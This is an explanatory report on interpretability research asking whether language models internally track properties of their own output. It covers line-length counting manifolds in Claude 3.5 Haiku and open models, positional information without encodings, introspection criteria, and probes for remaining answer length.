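# Do language models internally track properties of their own output?

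## What it means for a model to track its own output

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. As it writes, the text in progress has properties such as how long it already is, how much is still to come, whether the answer will turn out right, and whether the model produced the earlier words or somebody else inserted them. Nobody supplies these facts to the network, but researchers have looked for them in its internal activity as part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute between input and output. In this report, a model "tracks" a fact if its internal state carries information about that fact, which does not imply that the model is aware of it.

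### How a model generates text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their result to the vector already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write the update at layer ℓ as

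hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁) + MLP(h′ₗ),

where h′ₗ is the vector after the attention step. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is the hidden state.

After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Generation stops when the software picks a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) focuses on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers, 2,048 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

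Attention in these models reaches only backwards, so a hidden state depends on the text up to that point and on nothing later. Nor does the model keep a separate record of having written anything. If someone feeds a finished answer back in, every token gets the same hidden state that it had during generation, as Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much is Left?*

Language models receive no separate input that tracks their progress through a response. Transformers receive information about the order of tokens, usually as distances between them, but no count of how many have been written or how many remain. Chat formatting labels each turn as the user's or the assistant's, but the label doesn't distinguish the model's own words from a prefill, which is text that someone else places at the start of the assistant's turn. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping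 (2026) contrasts language models with the human body, which has dedicated receptors for the position of its limbs. Language models have no comparable channel for feedback about their own workings.

The network therefore has to compute any information about progress from the text, and it will learn to do so only if training rewards it. In pretraining, the first of two training phases, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text written by other people. The result is called a base model. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that the model is not exposed to the consequences of its own outputs in this phase, so it has no incentive to recognise them. Some tracking could still be useful, since correctly guessing that a list is nearly finished helps to predict what comes next.

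Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example answers, train it on preferences between pairs of answers, or use reinforcement learning to reward, for example, correct solutions. This phase typically trains only the assistant's side of the conversation. G. and Lindsey argue that a model can benefit from recognising that it is producing its own responses.

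### Four kinds of quantity

A user asks a model, "What is the capital of Australia? Use at most 20 tokens", and the model answers, "The capital of Australia is Canberra." If each word is one token, the full stop is the seventh token and the end-of-sequence token is the eighth. The position of interest is "Australia", the fourth token of the answer.

| Kind | Quantity | Value at "Australia" | How a researcher finds the true value |
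|---|---|---|---|
| Past output | Position in the answer | 4 | Counts the tokens |
| Past output | Characters so far | 24, with spaces | Counts the characters |
| Future output | Remaining length | 4 tokens, including end-of-sequence | Lets the answer finish |
| Future output | Coming correctness | Right | Checks the finished answer against a key |
| Source | Own words or a prefill | Own words | Set up the run |
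| Circumstances | Token budget left | 16 | Subtracts from the limit in the prompt |
| Circumstances | Test or real use | A test, if the question comes from a benchmark | Knows where the prompt came from |

Unlike past output, future output is usually not settled when the model reaches "Australia". The software often picks tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so the same four words can lead to "Sydney" or to a longer sentence with some history in it. A hidden state at "Australia" can hold at best an estimate of how such answers tend to continue. If an answer is cut off by the length limit, its remaining length has no true value, and Merzouk and colleagues leave such answers out.

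Hidden states depend only on the text, so a network of this design cannot distinguish its own output from an exact copy. If a user copies the model's output into the assistant's turn, the model computes exactly the same hidden states as if it had produced the words itself. It can still register how closely the text resembles what it would probably have written.

A model's circumstances are not strictly a property of its output. For example, whether a prompt comes from an examiner or a customer doesn't depend on what the model writes. A token budget is a mixed case, because the limit is part of the situation but the amount left depends on the output. Researchers look for both with the same methods they use for the other quantities, and both are relevant to situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in.

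### What "spontaneous" means

A model's representation of a quantity is spontaneous if it arises from ordinary training, without anyone having trained or prompted the model to represent that quantity. For example, a running word count is not spontaneous if the prompt tells the model to number each word. Researchers can read the hidden states to look for a count without affecting whether it is spontaneous, because reading them does not change the model.

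Comparing a base model with its post-trained versions can show whether pretraining is enough to produce the signal or whether some stage of post-training introduces it. G. and Lindsey made this comparison for self-recognition, using one model's checkpoints before and after each of three post-training stages.

Another way is to compare ordinary models with models trained for the task. Geiping trained models to answer questions about their own internals, such as how uncertain their next-token prediction was at a given word. Success shows that a network can learn to report such information, but not that an ordinary model does. The trained model is also limited evidence about the ordinary one, because in most of Geiping's tasks the internal quantities changed during training.

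It can also be hard to say what counts as "ordinary" training. Kazei notes that Llama 3's post-training included a stage that generated refusals for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly, whereas the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. If a Llama model has an internal signal that predicts whether its answer will be correct, the signal may therefore come partly from training with nearly that aim.

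### Three separate claims

Research on self-tracking makes claims of different strengths:

- A quantity is decodable if an outside predictor can recover it from the hidden states. The evidence is accuracy on new data, above what suitable controls achieve.
- A quantity is used if the model's own computation depends on it. The evidence is an intervention: the researcher changes the representation and the behaviour changes accordingly.
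- A quantity is reportable if the model can state it, and states it because of the internal state. The evidence is an accurate report that shifts when the researcher alters that state.

None of these follows automatically from another, and much confusion comes from treating the first as if it were the second.

### Decodable: probes, scores and rival explanations

The standard tool is the probe, a small predictor that researchers train on a model's hidden states without changing the model. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, ŷ = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For example, a researcher collects the hidden states at thousands of tokens, counts how many tokens followed each one, and fits w and b to predict that number. Researchers prefer linear probes because a more complex probe might compute the quantity from other information in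 the hidden state, even if the model never computed it.

A few conventions guard against false success:

- Held-out data are examples that the probe never met in training. If a researcher samples four answers to one question, all four go into the training set or all four into the test set. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that an earlier paper got inflated results from mixing them.
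- In a shuffled-label control, the researcher trains the same probe on scrambled targets, for instance by giving each hidden state the remaining length that belongs to another. If the scrambled version scores nearly as well, the real probe's score means little.
- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between predicted and true values. Guesses of 6 and 1 tokens against true values of 4 and 2 miss by 2 and 1, which makes an MAE of 1.5. The figure needs a yardstick, such as the error from guessing the median every time.
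- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer wins three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that a probe can recover a good deal of information about the input even from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. A failed probe is ambiguous too. *Representation in large language models* (2025) warns that it is poor evidence that the information is absent.

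A probe can pass all these checks without showing that the model tracks its own output. The model computes its hidden states from the text, so a reader of the text with enough computing power could in principle recover anything those states contain. The more interesting claim is that the quantity is easier to read from the hidden state than from the text. Testing this requires a second predictor that sees only the text, and such predictors often do well in this literature. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that, in the usual set-up, ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes at predicting correctness on new data. After such a result, the quantity can still be decoded from the hidden state, but there is no longer a reason to think the probe has found anything beyond the text.

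A probe can also succeed by picking up on the question's topic. A probe for remaining length may have learned only that proofs run long and trivia answers run short. A probe for correctness may have learned that the model tends to get questions mentioning 2025 wrong, because its training data stop earlier. To control for this, Kazei fits several predictors on features of the question alone, such as its wording, length and subject, and credits the hidden state only with the probe's improvement over the best of these predictors.

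A probe can also predict errors by detecting that a question is hard, without tracking the model's answer. Kirin compares this to a teacher who forecasts a wrong answer whenever the exercise is hard, and who will often be right without watching the student. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty fixed. In Kirin's main test of this kind, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, but a simple classifier that saw only the text did as well, so the visible text could still explain the result.

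### Used: steering, ablation and patching

Belinkov attributes the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses to the probing procedure. Researchers train the probe after the model, and the probe's score doesn't depend on what the model does with the information. Barez and colleagues add that a hidden state may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In Villuri and colleagues' most striking case, a small model answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions, while a probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

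To test for use, researchers interfere with the hidden states while the model runs:

- Steering adds a vector to the hidden state, h̃ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. If v is the direction a length probe found, the researcher checks whether answers get longer as α rises.
- Ablation removes part of the hidden state. To delete what lies along a probe's direction w, the researcher computes h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, and then checks whether the model still stops at a sensible place.
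- Patching replaces part of the hidden state with the corresponding part from another run. The researcher might copy the length component from a run with a long answer into a run with a short one and see whether the short answer grows.

Ablation tests whether the information is necessary for the behaviour, and patching tests whether it is sufficient to shift it. Both can mislead. A model may hold the same information in several places, so unchanged behaviour after an ablation does not prove that the model doesn't use it. Steering results are the easiest of the three to over-interpret, because a push along one direction may disturb several features at once. The natural control is a push of the same size in a random direction. Steering can also show that a direction is able to control length without showing that the undisturbed model uses it, a distinction Merzouk and colleagues summarise as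 "Usability is not use". Some directions do not even give this control. G. and Lindsey could readily decode how uncertain a model's next prediction was, but steering along that representation barely changed the uncertainty.

### Reportable: when a self-description counts

A correct self-description is weak evidence, because a model can produce one without drawing on its internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for introspective awareness. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different report. A model that describes itself as a transformer because its training data described it that way does not meet this condition. Third, the state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. Fourth, the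 report must draw on a representation of being in that state, not merely on an impulse to say a certain word. Lindsey concedes that the experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the term "causal bypass" for failures of grounding in which a report relies on signals that correlate with its subject but have no causal connection to it. They found that straightforward training on correct reports produces causal bypass. One remedy is to change the hidden states while leaving the visible text alone, as *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does, so that the model cannot get the answer by rereading the text.

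A model can also learn to use information about its output before it learns to report it. In the experiments in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), faithful self-report emerged much later in training than the behaviour it described. A model may therefore keep a count of how much it has written even if it cannot state that count. A correct answer is not proof that the model kept a count either, since it may have recounted the words in its context.

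## Testing for position and running counts

The easiest properties to test for are those that depend only on the existing text, such as the number of tokens before the current one or the number of characters in the current line so far, because researchers can find the true value at every token by counting. For line length, they have gone further than probing and traced most of the steps by which a model computes the count and acts on it.

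### Position without a position signal

Attention on its own takes little account of word order. An attention step runs several heads in parallel, and each head computes a weighted average of vectors from the current token and the tokens before it. Reordering the terms of an average doesn't change the result. Developers therefore usually add a positional encoding, which either marks each token with its absolute position or adjusts the attention weights according to the distance between tokens.

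*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram et al., 2022) compares models trained with and without positional encodings. At 1.3 billion parameters, leaving out the encoding only slightly worsened predictions of unseen text, as measured by perplexity (lower is better). The model without positional encoding reached 13.10, compared with 13.05 for a model with learned position vectors and 12.51 for the best of the three encodings tested.

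They then trained a probe on each layer to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023. On the first layer, the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers, the hidden states clearly encoded position, and by the middle of the network the probe was about as accurate as one trained on the model with learned position vectors. It was more precise near the start of a text.

To find out whether the model used this information, Haviv and colleagues picked a token at random, shuffled the tokens before it and measured how badly the model predicted it. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11, and they conclude that the model uses position. However, shuffling also destroys phrases and grammar, so the test shows that the model depends on word order, but not that it depends on a count.

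Their explanation is that each token in these models can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so the number of tokens it can attend to equals its position. The fifth token, for example, can attend to five tokens. As a control, they trained a masked language model, which fills in blanks and lets every token attend to the whole text. Without positional encoding, its perplexity was 147, compared with about 4 for the same design with an encoding.

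A proof by Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, shows how averaging can produce a position. Suppose that every text begins with a special start token, and that one entry of each token's vector is 1 for the start token and 0 for all others. Suppose also that one head gives every token the same score. At the t-th token, the head spreads its attention evenly over t tokens, and the average of that entry is

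(1 + 0 + … + 0) / t = 1/t.

The feed-forward step can then convert 1/t into t. The average is 0.25 at the fourth token and 0.20 at the fifth, and these values are easy to tell apart. The gap between neighbouring averages is 1/(t(t + 1)), so by the hundredth token it is only about 0.0001. A count of this kind would become less precise as the text goes on, as Haviv and colleagues' probe did.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns in small trained models and found that the patterns in models without positional encoding most resembled those in models that encode the distance between tokens. They also proved that later layers can compute these distances once an earlier layer has recovered absolute positions.

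Tracking the order of earlier tokens is a separate task from counting them. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, points out that a model without positional encoding needs more than one layer to track order. At the third token of "a b c" and "b a c", a single layer averages over the same three vectors and gets the same result. A second layer averages over the first layer's outputs, which already differ at the first token because the first layer can attend only to "a" in one text and only to "b" in the other. Irie traces the finding that multi-layer models work without positional encoding to experiments from 2019, which later papers often overlooked.

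*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) gives another account. Adjacent tokens average over nearly the same set of vectors, so their hidden states resemble each other more than those of distant tokens do. If, for simplicity, attention is even and the token vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another, the cosine similarity between the average of the first m vectors and the average of the first n, with m smaller than n, is √(m/n). (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The fourth and fifth tokens then have a similarity of 0.89, and the fourth and sixth 0.82. A network could in principle reconstruct the order of the tokens from such differences.

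Zuo and colleagues compared each token's hidden state with those of two earlier tokens and measured how often the nearer token's was more similar. Chance would give a score of 0.5. They used small six-layer models trained on four tasks, such as adding numbers and reversing strings of digits. The score was about 0.5 for the token vectors entering the network and at least 0.80 after one layer. An older hypothesis held that position is encoded in the spread of the numbers within each hidden state, which tends to shrink as a token averages over more predecessors. In the trained models, this spread was a less reliable guide to token order than similarity was.

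The same score was 0.97 or higher after one layer in untrained models. The pattern appeared on every task with ordinary random starting weights, but disappeared when the weights were unusually large. Successfully probing for position is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to track anything, because backward-looking attention supplies much of the information before training.

These experiments also measure position from the start of the whole text, including anything a user wrote. To represent how far it is into its own answer, a model would need to count from a later point, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Line breaking needs this kind of count, because the count has to restart at every newline.

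### The line-breaking task

Language models train on a lot of text with a maximum line width, including source code, email archives and court rulings. To predict such text well, a model must predict where the lines end. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer Anthropic, does this. The model is not given the line width or the number of characters in each token. Counting tokens would give only a rough estimate of a line's length, since tokens average about 4.5 characters but vary widely.

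The researchers removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, always breaking between words. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the newlines in the right places with high probability.

In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, the line width is 50 characters. The first two lines have 49 and 47 characters, and the third so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". After each of its seven words, the running count is 7, 12, 19, 26, 30, 35 and 42. The next word, "aluminum", takes nine characters with the space before it and would bring the line to 51, so the correct next token is a newline. In a variant about element 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46.

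These two finished lines do not determine the width exactly. The first stopped at 49 because "the" would have taken it to 53, so the width could be anything from 49 to 52. The second line allows anything from 47 to 54, which doesn't narrow the range further. At a width of 51 or 52, "aluminum" would fit, so a newline is likely but not certain. Haiku gave it a probability of 0.79.

Gurnee and colleagues found a representation of each quantity that the calculation needs:

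| Quantity | Value after "called" | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Characters on the line so far | 42 | At each token, from the first few layers |
| Line width | 50 | At the newline tokens |
| Characters remaining | 8 | At the current token, about a third of the way through the network |
| Length of the next word | 9, with its space | In late layers |
| Decision | Break the line | In late layers |

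They located these with a dictionary of features, each of which is a direction in the hidden state. A separate network learns the dictionary by rewriting each hidden state as a sum of a few of these directions. For the example above, the researchers traced which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model produced the newline.

### A curve that looks like a line to a probe

A linear probe on the hidden state after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. Despite this accuracy, Gurnee and colleagues found that the model does not store the count along a single direction.

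The researchers averaged the layer 2 hidden states separately for each count from 1 to 150. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the 150 averages. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance. Within those six dimensions, the averages lie in order of count along one twisting curve, and in the first three dimensions the curve resembles a helix. Such curves are the "manifolds" in the paper's title.

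Ten features from the dictionary each cover part of this curve, and each is active only over a limited range of counts. For example, the feature that responds to roughly 35 to 55 characters is active at "called". At most counts, two neighbouring features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The ranges get wider as the count rises. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

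An idealised helix shows how a linear probe can succeed on a curve. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, describe one by

h(c) = (cos(2πc/T), sin(2πc/T), c/T),

where c is the count and T is the number of characters in one full turn. A probe that reads the third coordinate and multiplies it by T recovers c perfectly. The other two coordinates go round in a circle, and the probe ignores them. In the same way, someone on a spiral staircase can work out how many steps they have climbed from their height alone, although the staircase also turns.

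The difference matters for causal tests. If a researcher ablates only the direction the probe found, this removes the height but leaves the place on the circle. That place is enough to recover the count as long as the counts span less than one full turn. The model's behaviour might then hardly change, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the count.

Gurnee and colleagues had a related difficulty. They began with one-dimensional probes and patching, but made little progress until they learned from the dictionary features what to look for. Some of their early probes targeted quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a blend of token position and line width.

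A model that placed 150 counts along a single direction would need either very long vectors for the high counts or gaps too small to distinguish from noise. A curve through six dimensions keeps the vectors at similar lengths and still separates neighbouring counts. Because the curve is tightly packed, the similarity between the vectors for two counts falls as the counts get further apart, turns negative and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where near neighbours attracted each other and all other pairs repelled.

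The representation is also imprecise. A second kind of probe, trained to choose among the 150 possible counts, had a typical error (root mean squared) of 5 characters after layer 1. In the "aluminum" example, the word is one character too long to fit, so an estimate this rough could easily give the wrong answer. The representation becomes more precise over the next few layers.

### From token lengths to a decision

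The vector that enters the network for each token already reflects the token's length in characters, and the count starts from these lengths. In the first layer (layer 0), five attention heads do most of the initial counting, each using the last newline as a reference point.

For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends to the newline. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, until the newline is out of range. The amount of attention on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens have passed since it, and the head converts this into characters at about four per token. If a head stays on the newline for s tokens and can then reach back over r more, it contributes an estimate of about 4s characters while it attends to the newline and about 4(s + r) once it no longer does. With s = 4 and r = 8, the estimates are 16 and 48. The head also raises its estimate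 if the tokens within its range are longer than average, and lowers it if they are shorter.

In Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction, the share of attention on a start token indicates the distance from it. Haiku's heads do something similar with the newline, so the count restarts on each line.

Each layer 0 head writes a nearly straight line into the hidden state. The heads have different values of s and r, and their outputs add up to the curve. The five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that attention affects the count representation four times as much as the feed-forward steps do.

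Attention heads also carry out the next step, comparing the count with the line width. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier one, and gives most weight to the tokens whose keys best match the query. Here the count is stored at the current token and the width at the newline. In the hidden state, the vector for a count of 42 is most similar to the vector for a width of 42, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. Certain heads, called boundary heads, rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a similarity of nearly 1. A boundary head with an offset of 8 would respond most strongly at "called", where the count is 42 and the width is 50.

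The comparison depends on the curve. If the model stored count and width as single numbers, matching a count of 42 to a width of 50 would amount to multiplying them. That product would grow steadily with the count, so it would not peak near the end of the line.

A single boundary head can't distinguish some numbers of remaining characters. For example, one such head responds about equally when 5 and when 17 characters remain. Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and their combined output separates all the values in the relevant range. Two dimensions account for 92% of the variance in that output.

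The last step compares the characters remaining with the length of the next, unwritten word. In the example, a feature that promotes "aluminum" is already active at "called", so this step relies on a short-range prediction of the model's own output. If i characters remain and the next word needs j, the word fits when i − j ≥ 0. The model represents the two lengths in nearly perpendicular parts of the hidden state, which lets a plane separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

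On real text, that plane predicted whether the next token should be a newline with an AUROC of 0.91. Some errors come from using a simple three-dimensional classifier, and others from Haiku's wrong guesses about the next word. The newline prediction seems to depend only on Haiku's most likely next word. Gurnee and colleagues found no sign that the model shifts probability to the newline from every word that would be too long for the line.

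They left parts of the process unexplained, including how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width and how it handles words that span several tokens.

### Causal tests of the count

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues first ablated the count subspace (the few dimensions that contain the curve) at one early layer and, for comparison, a random subspace of the same size. Ablating the count subspace made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a newline and changed them little elsewhere.

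The ablation shows that line breaking needs something in this subspace. A more specific test replaced one count with another. At the end of the "aluminum" line, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for the true count and added the average for a different count c:

h̃ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

They did this at three adjacent early layers and for the last two tokens, keeping the count at "also" six characters below the count at "called" so that the two stayed consistent. Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace changed whether the model broke the line. The equivalent substitution for characters remaining, in its two-dimensional subspace, also changed the prediction. These substitutions are the study's most direct evidence on whether the model uses these counts, because the model behaved as if the line had a different length while the visible text stayed the same. The researchers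 report them for a single prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues also used their account of the mechanism to predict a failure. In git diffs, which list changes to files, some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend instead to the characters "@@". These characters mark a place where a line count might sensibly restart. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to the inserted characters as well, which disrupted the newline prediction.

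They call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. To see how specific the effect was, they inserted 180 different two-character strings in the same positions. With most of them, the newline remained the most likely next token. A few substantially disrupted the prediction, and most of those were code symbols or delimiters, such as ">>" and "}}". The strings that drew the most attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the prediction most. The effect also appeared in prompts that asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

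### Reproductions in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot inspect it. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the probing part of the study on models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. In the table, newline accuracy is the share of line ends where the model's top prediction contained a newline.

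| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.791 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (Gemma 3 family) | 0.491 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (GPT-2 family) | 0.363 | 6 |

Most of these models represent the count, but the layer where a probe reads it best varies widely and is never one of the first two. In the stronger models, the average hidden states again form a helix-like curve. This curve is simpler than Haiku's, since three dimensions capture at least 93.9% of the variance in those averages.

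Model size does not explain the differences in accuracy. The largest GPT-2 model has several times as many parameters as Pythia-410m but predicted 19.7% of the newlines, compared with Pythia's 63.8%. T-Tech suggests that training data matter more, particularly the amount of formatted text. The Pythia models are base models, so ordinary pretraining is enough to produce the count.

Probe scores in the table only loosely match how well models predict newlines. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m but gets little more than half as many newlines right. A linear probe recovers the count poorly from Gemma-3-4B, although that model's family predicts newlines well. This may be because the curve in Gemma-3-4B is hard to read along a single direction.

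T-Tech also estimated how far apart two counts must be for the curve to make a full turn. In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2 models, the distance was about 155, close to the 150-character lines in the test. A count's position on the circle would therefore almost determine the count in these models, so ablating one probe direction could be a poor test of whether they use it. Because the distance is so close to the line width, it is also unclear whether the turn is a fixed property of the model or reflects the range of counts that the researchers chose.

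All of T-Tech's evidence is correlational, but Todd and colleagues added causal tests in Llama-3.1-8B. Their probe, like T-Tech's, worked best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86. Three dimensions accounted for 96.8% of the variance in the average hidden states. When they ablated those dimensions, the model's line-breaking errors increased sharply at every width they tested, while ablating three random dimensions had little or no effect.

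They also tested whether a cleaner helix would make the model better at the task. On lines of up to 300 characters, the original model missed the correct width by 13.5 characters on average. Training a small set of additional weights on correct newlines reduced the error to 4.6. A second set, trained only to move the layer 5 hidden states closer to an ideal helix, reduced it to 7.3.

However, copying just the improved helix from either trained model into the original reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Line breaking depends on the count subspace, but imprecision in the helix seems to explain little of the original model's error. Both kinds of training must also have changed something else, possibly the estimate of the line width. The original model's error was 32.9 characters when it had only one to three earlier lines from which to estimate the width, and much smaller when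 it had more.

### From reading text to writing it

In nearly all of these experiments, the model read text that the researchers supplied rather than text it had written. Haiku, for example, was given the sentence about aluminum, and the researchers examined its prediction for the next token.

The results carry over to writing in one respect. Haiku's hidden states depend only on the text, so it would have computed the same count if it had written the line itself.

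For the same reason, the count measures the length of the current line, whether the model or someone else wrote it. The experiments support the claim that the model tracks line length, but not the stronger claim that it tracks how much it has written, which would require distinguishing its own words from other text.

The tests also don't show how accurate the count is over a long stretch of the model's own text. Every earlier line in the test documents was wrapped to the true width. When a model writes its own text and breaks a line too early, it infers the width of later lines partly from that short line, so errors could build up.

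The closest evidence on a model's own writing comes from Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, the model almost always wrote exactly the requested number of words. At 24 words, the median error was under 4 words.

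Three attention heads at layer 18 connect the sentence in progress to the length requested in the prompt. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another becomes active around the middle, and the third peaks at the end, so their combined output rises as the target approaches. To test whether the stored length controls the ending, Dunefsky and colleagues took a prompt for a long sentence and replaced its hidden state at the token "-word", just after the number, with the one from a prompt for a shorter sentence. When they did this at layers 4 to 18, the requested last word became much more likely at the point where the shorter sentence would have ended. From layer 19 on, the patch had almost no effect.

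The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Given two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would end after about the same number of characters. Patching the tokens that closed the first two strings changed the predicted length of the third accordingly. In this setting, Dunefsky and colleagues found one curve for the target length and another for the current position. The heads align these curves the way Haiku's boundary heads align width and count.

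The mechanism therefore operates while a model composes its own sentences, and it is not unique to Haiku or to line breaking. In the sentence task, though, the prompt specified the length, so the model did not choose the target. In the string task, the model inferred the length without instruction, but from text the researchers supplied.

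## Testing for how much output remains

Most prompts, unlike those in Dunefsky and colleagues' sentence task, don't specify a length. The model still has to stop somewhere, and its hidden states might encode a prediction of how much output remains.

A probe can predict the remaining length fairly well even if the model doesn't track it. Answers to similar questions tend to have similar lengths, and every answer is closer to its end at the hundredth token than at the tenth. The significance of a probe's error therefore depends on which simpler predictors the probe outperforms.

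### Remaining length and its baselines

Merzouk and colleagues define the remaining length at token t as

rₜ = T − t,

where T is the total number of tokens in the answer, including the end-of-sequence token. They compare three ways of predicting it:

- The constant median is the same guess at every token: the median remaining length in the dataset.
- The countdown uses a linear probe once, at the last token of the prompt, to predict the total length. It then subtracts one for each token the model writes.
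- The per-token probe is a linear probe that reads the hidden state at every token of the answer.

Their toy example is a four-token answer to the question "How old is the son?":

| Predictor | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True remaining length | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Constant median | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Countdown | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Per-token probe | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |

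The per-token probe is off by 2, 0, 2 and 0 tokens, an average of 1.0. Unlike a countdown, it can raise its prediction from one token to the next, as it does here from 3 to 4. If the per-token probe beats the constant median, the hidden states carry some information about remaining length. If it also beats the countdown, the hidden states during the answer carry information about remaining length beyond what the prompt provided.

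Engineers had predicted answer lengths before, mainly to schedule requests on shared hardware, but they used nonlinear predictors, whose success is weaker evidence about the model itself.

### Results on ordinary answers

The main tests used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. Two of the seven datasets are synthetic. In Count, the model has to count from 0 up to a number no greater than 300, and in Countdown it has to count down to 0, so the prompt fixes the length of the answer. The other five contain natural-language questions. The models sampled their answers at random, up to 1,024 tokens. The table gives the MAE in tokens for Llama-3.1-8B.

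| Dataset | Content | Constant median | Countdown | Per-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Counting up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Countdown | Counting down | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice with reasoning | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | Long reasoning problems | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
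| TriviaQA | Trivia | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

On GSM8K, reading the prompt's last hidden state cut the error from 70.2 to 44.0 tokens, and reading the hidden state at every token cut it to 36.6. The per-token probe beat the constant median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset that Merzouk and colleagues ran. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 combinations, came within a token of it in two, and lost to it in five. On MMLU-Pro and OpenThoughts-1k, it did not improve on the countdown for either Llama or Olmo.

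The countdown is given the exact number of tokens written so far, while the probe has to recover that number from the hidden state. The probe could therefore do worse than the countdown even if the later hidden states contain new information.

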